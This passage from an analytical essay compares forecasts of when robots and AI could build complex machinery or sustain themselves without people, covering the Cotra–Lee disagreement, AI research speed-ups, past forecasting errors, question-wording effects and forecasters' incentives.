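Building a house resembles the assembly milestone in that robots would have to work through a long job, handle heavy and awkward parts, and correct their own mistakes. But a wall can be five millimetres out of place and still stand, so success in 2032 would be good evidence that robots can work autonomously and weak evidence that they can achieve close fits and keep surfaces clean.

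In the same series, 31 forecasters give an 80% chance that a company or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. That figure moved nine percentage points in one week, which can easily happen with so few forecasters.

Much larger surveys exist, but they are older. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers expected AI to become able to install the electrical wiring in a new home around 2040. Grace's list of tasks did not include building a lithography machine. The answers are now mainly of historical interest because they predate most of the progress in robot dexterity described earlier.

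| Forecaster | What the forecast concerns | Date | Nearest milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | AI that could keep copying itself without people | More likely than not by early 2036 | Self-sustaining |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | The same | Median 50 years away, under 10% within 20 years | Self-sustaining |
| Cotra, April 2026 | Parity in AI production | Mid-2032 | Self-sustaining, if it lasts |
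| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | Parity in AI production and war | Late 2034 | Self-sustaining, if it lasts |
| Erdil, reported by Patel | Full automation | 2040 | Supply-chain or later |
| 16 Metaculus users, listed by exmateriae | Robots build a small house | August 2032 | Assembly, with much looser fits |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI wires a new home | About 2040 | Part of assembly, with looser fits |
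| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | None |

### Why Cotra and Lee are 40 years apart

Lee and Cotra disagree most about robot bodies. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, and he estimates that going from a prototype to mass production would take another 10 to 20. If the mental abilities do take ten years, his median of 50 years leaves roughly 20 to 30 for developing a good enough body and for all other delays. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said she expects AI to beat the best experts at all computer work in the early 2030s. She thinks it might then take only a year or two for AI to control enough machines to make more of itself.

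Lee compares the human body, which works for decades, with a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two and needs repairs within days. He suspects that conventional engineering may never match some features of the body, such as a finger that heals after a cut. He points out that aeroplanes fly very well, but nobody can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

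Cotra replies that if AI minds were ready, they would already have tens of thousands of humanoids to control, with more coming every year. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines, perhaps with bigger knobs. Cotra's argument is more convincing for one scanner, because a crew of robots could run on mains power, keep spares and use simple grippers. Lee's is stronger for the self-sustaining milestone, because battery limits and repairs would be multiplied across millions of robots.

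They also disagree about how much AI will speed up research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Better algorithms provide only part of that improvement, and more computing power provides the rest. If computing power grew no faster than before, the algorithms had to improve more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts their speed-up at two to three times, and then uses a simple model:

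speed of progress in algorithms ∝ √(researchers' labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the speed takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes each researcher about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12 times.

Nobody knows whether robotics would speed up in the same way. If it did, with robot testing time in place of computing power and held constant, ten times as much labour would make progress √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. Lee's 20 to 30 years would then shrink to between 6 and 10. If testing mattered three times as much as labour, progress would be only 1.8 times as fast, and 11 to 17 years would remain. Much of the gap between Cotra and Lee could therefore depend on how often engineers have to wait for a real robot to wear out.

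There are reasons to doubt the tenfold figure itself. METR had to redact most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, these estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Success on tidy problems may therefore not carry over to messy ones, though AI could still speed up research greatly by doing many short tasks.

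In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin explains that AI improves fastest where a computer can check its answers automatically, as it can with code, and that nobody outside the AI companies seems to know how far those gains spread to other work. A robot can find out within seconds whether it has plugged in a cable correctly, but it may not find out for weeks that it has left strain in a mirror mount.

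The last disagreement is about the final 1% of the work, which Lee expects companies to leave to people and Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over. This disagreement matters most for the self-sustaining milestone, which allows no human help. Lee says a rapid rise in humanoids that can simply replace workers would change his mind, and automation might then reach 100% after a decade or so. The current boom in humanoids doesn't yet meet that condition, since few of them do useful work.

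Neither side is likely to persuade the other by argument alone. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change point to about 150 years of roughly 2% annual growth, a rate that electricity and computers sustained but didn't raise. People who expect fast change point to the past 10,000 years, over which growth has already sped up many times over. The first group thinks enthusiasts always overlook bottlenecks, while the second thinks sceptics treat every bottleneck as impossible to overcome.

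### How earlier forecasts fared

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can. By 1985, robots welded car bodies but did little other skilled work.

Manufacturing specialists did no better. The Society of Manufacturing Engineers and the University of Michigan surveyed experts in the late 1970s. The experts expected sensors to give robots nearly human ability in assembly by 1990, and automation to replace half the labour in final car assembly by 1995. People still do most of that work more than 30 years later. The predictions about driverless cars from Google, Ford and Lyft were also too optimistic.

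Sceptics have also made mistakes. Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, including that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo opened a service much like that to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks has stressed that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck, so he might not count it. It is too early to judge his prediction that dexterous robot hands won't be generally available before 2030.

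Software has often progressed faster than recent forecasts predicted. The researchers in Grace's survey thought AI would need about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. Wiblin reports that an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry in 2026, only three years after the survey. The researchers also got the order wrong, because they expected AI to wire a house before it reached that level in mathematics.

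Some people changed their minds quickly. Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work. Two months later, Karpathy compared their effect on programming to a magnitude-9 earthquake.

Cotra had a similar experience. In January 2026 she forecast the length of the software tasks that the best AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human engineer. Her median was 24 hours, compared with about 5 at the time. By early March the best AI was already estimated at about 12 hours, though this was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative.

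The AI Futures Project, by contrast, at first predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numbers in their scenario and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised that estimate to 75%. In November, after METR's report, the group concluded that AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted for that date.

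The group's forecasts have since changed a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for when a company would value an AI more than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a date that shifts by more than a year in that time can't be very precise.

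These cases are famous, so they can't show how often forecasters are wrong, but they suggest that the direction of the error depends on the subject. People have tended to expect robots in everyday use too early and, lately, advances in software too late. Laboratory robots have also sometimes beaten expectations, as they did with Benjie Holson's household challenges. Building a single scanner is a demonstration, which favours an early date, but it requires the kind of reliability that has usually taken years to achieve.

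Lee was too optimistic about delivery robots, and Cotra has repeatedly underestimated software. Both now lean away from their earlier errors, perhaps because they learned from them, and each could be right about the part of the problem they know best.

### How the wording moves the answer

In Grace's survey, for example, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. People asked about occupations had first thought about particular jobs, including which might be automated last, and this may have brought the hardest cases to mind. Someone asked about "making computer chips" might likewise give an earlier date than someone asked about polishing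 mirrors, fitting hoses and finding leaks.

People can use the same term for different things even within one conversation. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel where seven or eight of the ten speakers thought that by 2030 AI would probably be able to do everything people can do. Eight of the ten also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she questioned them, some switched to a much weaker meaning of "artificial general intelligence". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, from a new capability to human extinction, and only some of them require robots.

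What counts as parity depends on which two worlds a forecaster compares. Cotra's farming example compares a world without people to a world without machines. Nobody can make modern chips without machines, so on that reading any output from robots alone would count as parity in chip-making. Greenblatt instead compares a world without people to one where people still have 2020's AI and presumably all their ordinary machines. Chip factories already worked in 2020, so robots would have to match a working industry. Cotra warns that changing the definition can double or triple a median forecast that is only a few years away.

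A forecast of when robots will be "able to" do something also needs to specify a success rate. METR's best-known measure uses tasks that AI completes half the time. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that AI always succeeds at about a third of such tasks, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks where AI sometimes succeeds. Similarly, a robot that can't reach a socket behind a panel won't reach it by trying again.

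It is also easy to misread the gap between two medians. Suppose robots must pass two stages, each of which has a 60% chance of taking 2 years and a 40% chance of taking 10, independently of the other. The median for each stage is 2 years, but the two together take:

- 4 years, with a chance of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%
- 12 years, with a chance of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%
- 20 years, with a chance of 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

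The median for both stages is therefore 12 years, not 4. In Greenblatt's actual forecasts, the medians for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top experts at all remote work are about 3.5 years apart. But if research parity arrives before 2035, he expects the second step to take only about 1.75 years. For the same reason, Cotra may expect robots to follow AI research more quickly than the two and a half years between her medians suggest.

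### Who gains from an early date

AI companies need investors to pay for chips and data centres years before the income arrives, so they benefit when people expect great things soon. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years. In November, Anthropic said in a document for prospective shareholders that it might soon pass its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors in such a document, which makes the statement more credible than one made in an interview or at a product launch.

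Robot makers have a similar interest, though some of their founders are frank. Karol Hausman, who co-founded Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, himself included, are bad at judging which robot achievements are impressive. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics startup Genesis AI, called handling objects the field's central unsolved problem.

People who warn about dangerous AI can also benefit from predicting near dates, because urgency brings attention and donations. Sceptical writers have an incentive to please their readers too. But these incentives are a rather poor guide to what people forecast. Erdil, whose company would profit from automation, gives a much later date than Kokotajlo, who does not sell robots. Metaculus users perhaps have the least reason to favour a particular year, since the site scores them on accuracy, but only 16 of them have answered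 the question about the house.
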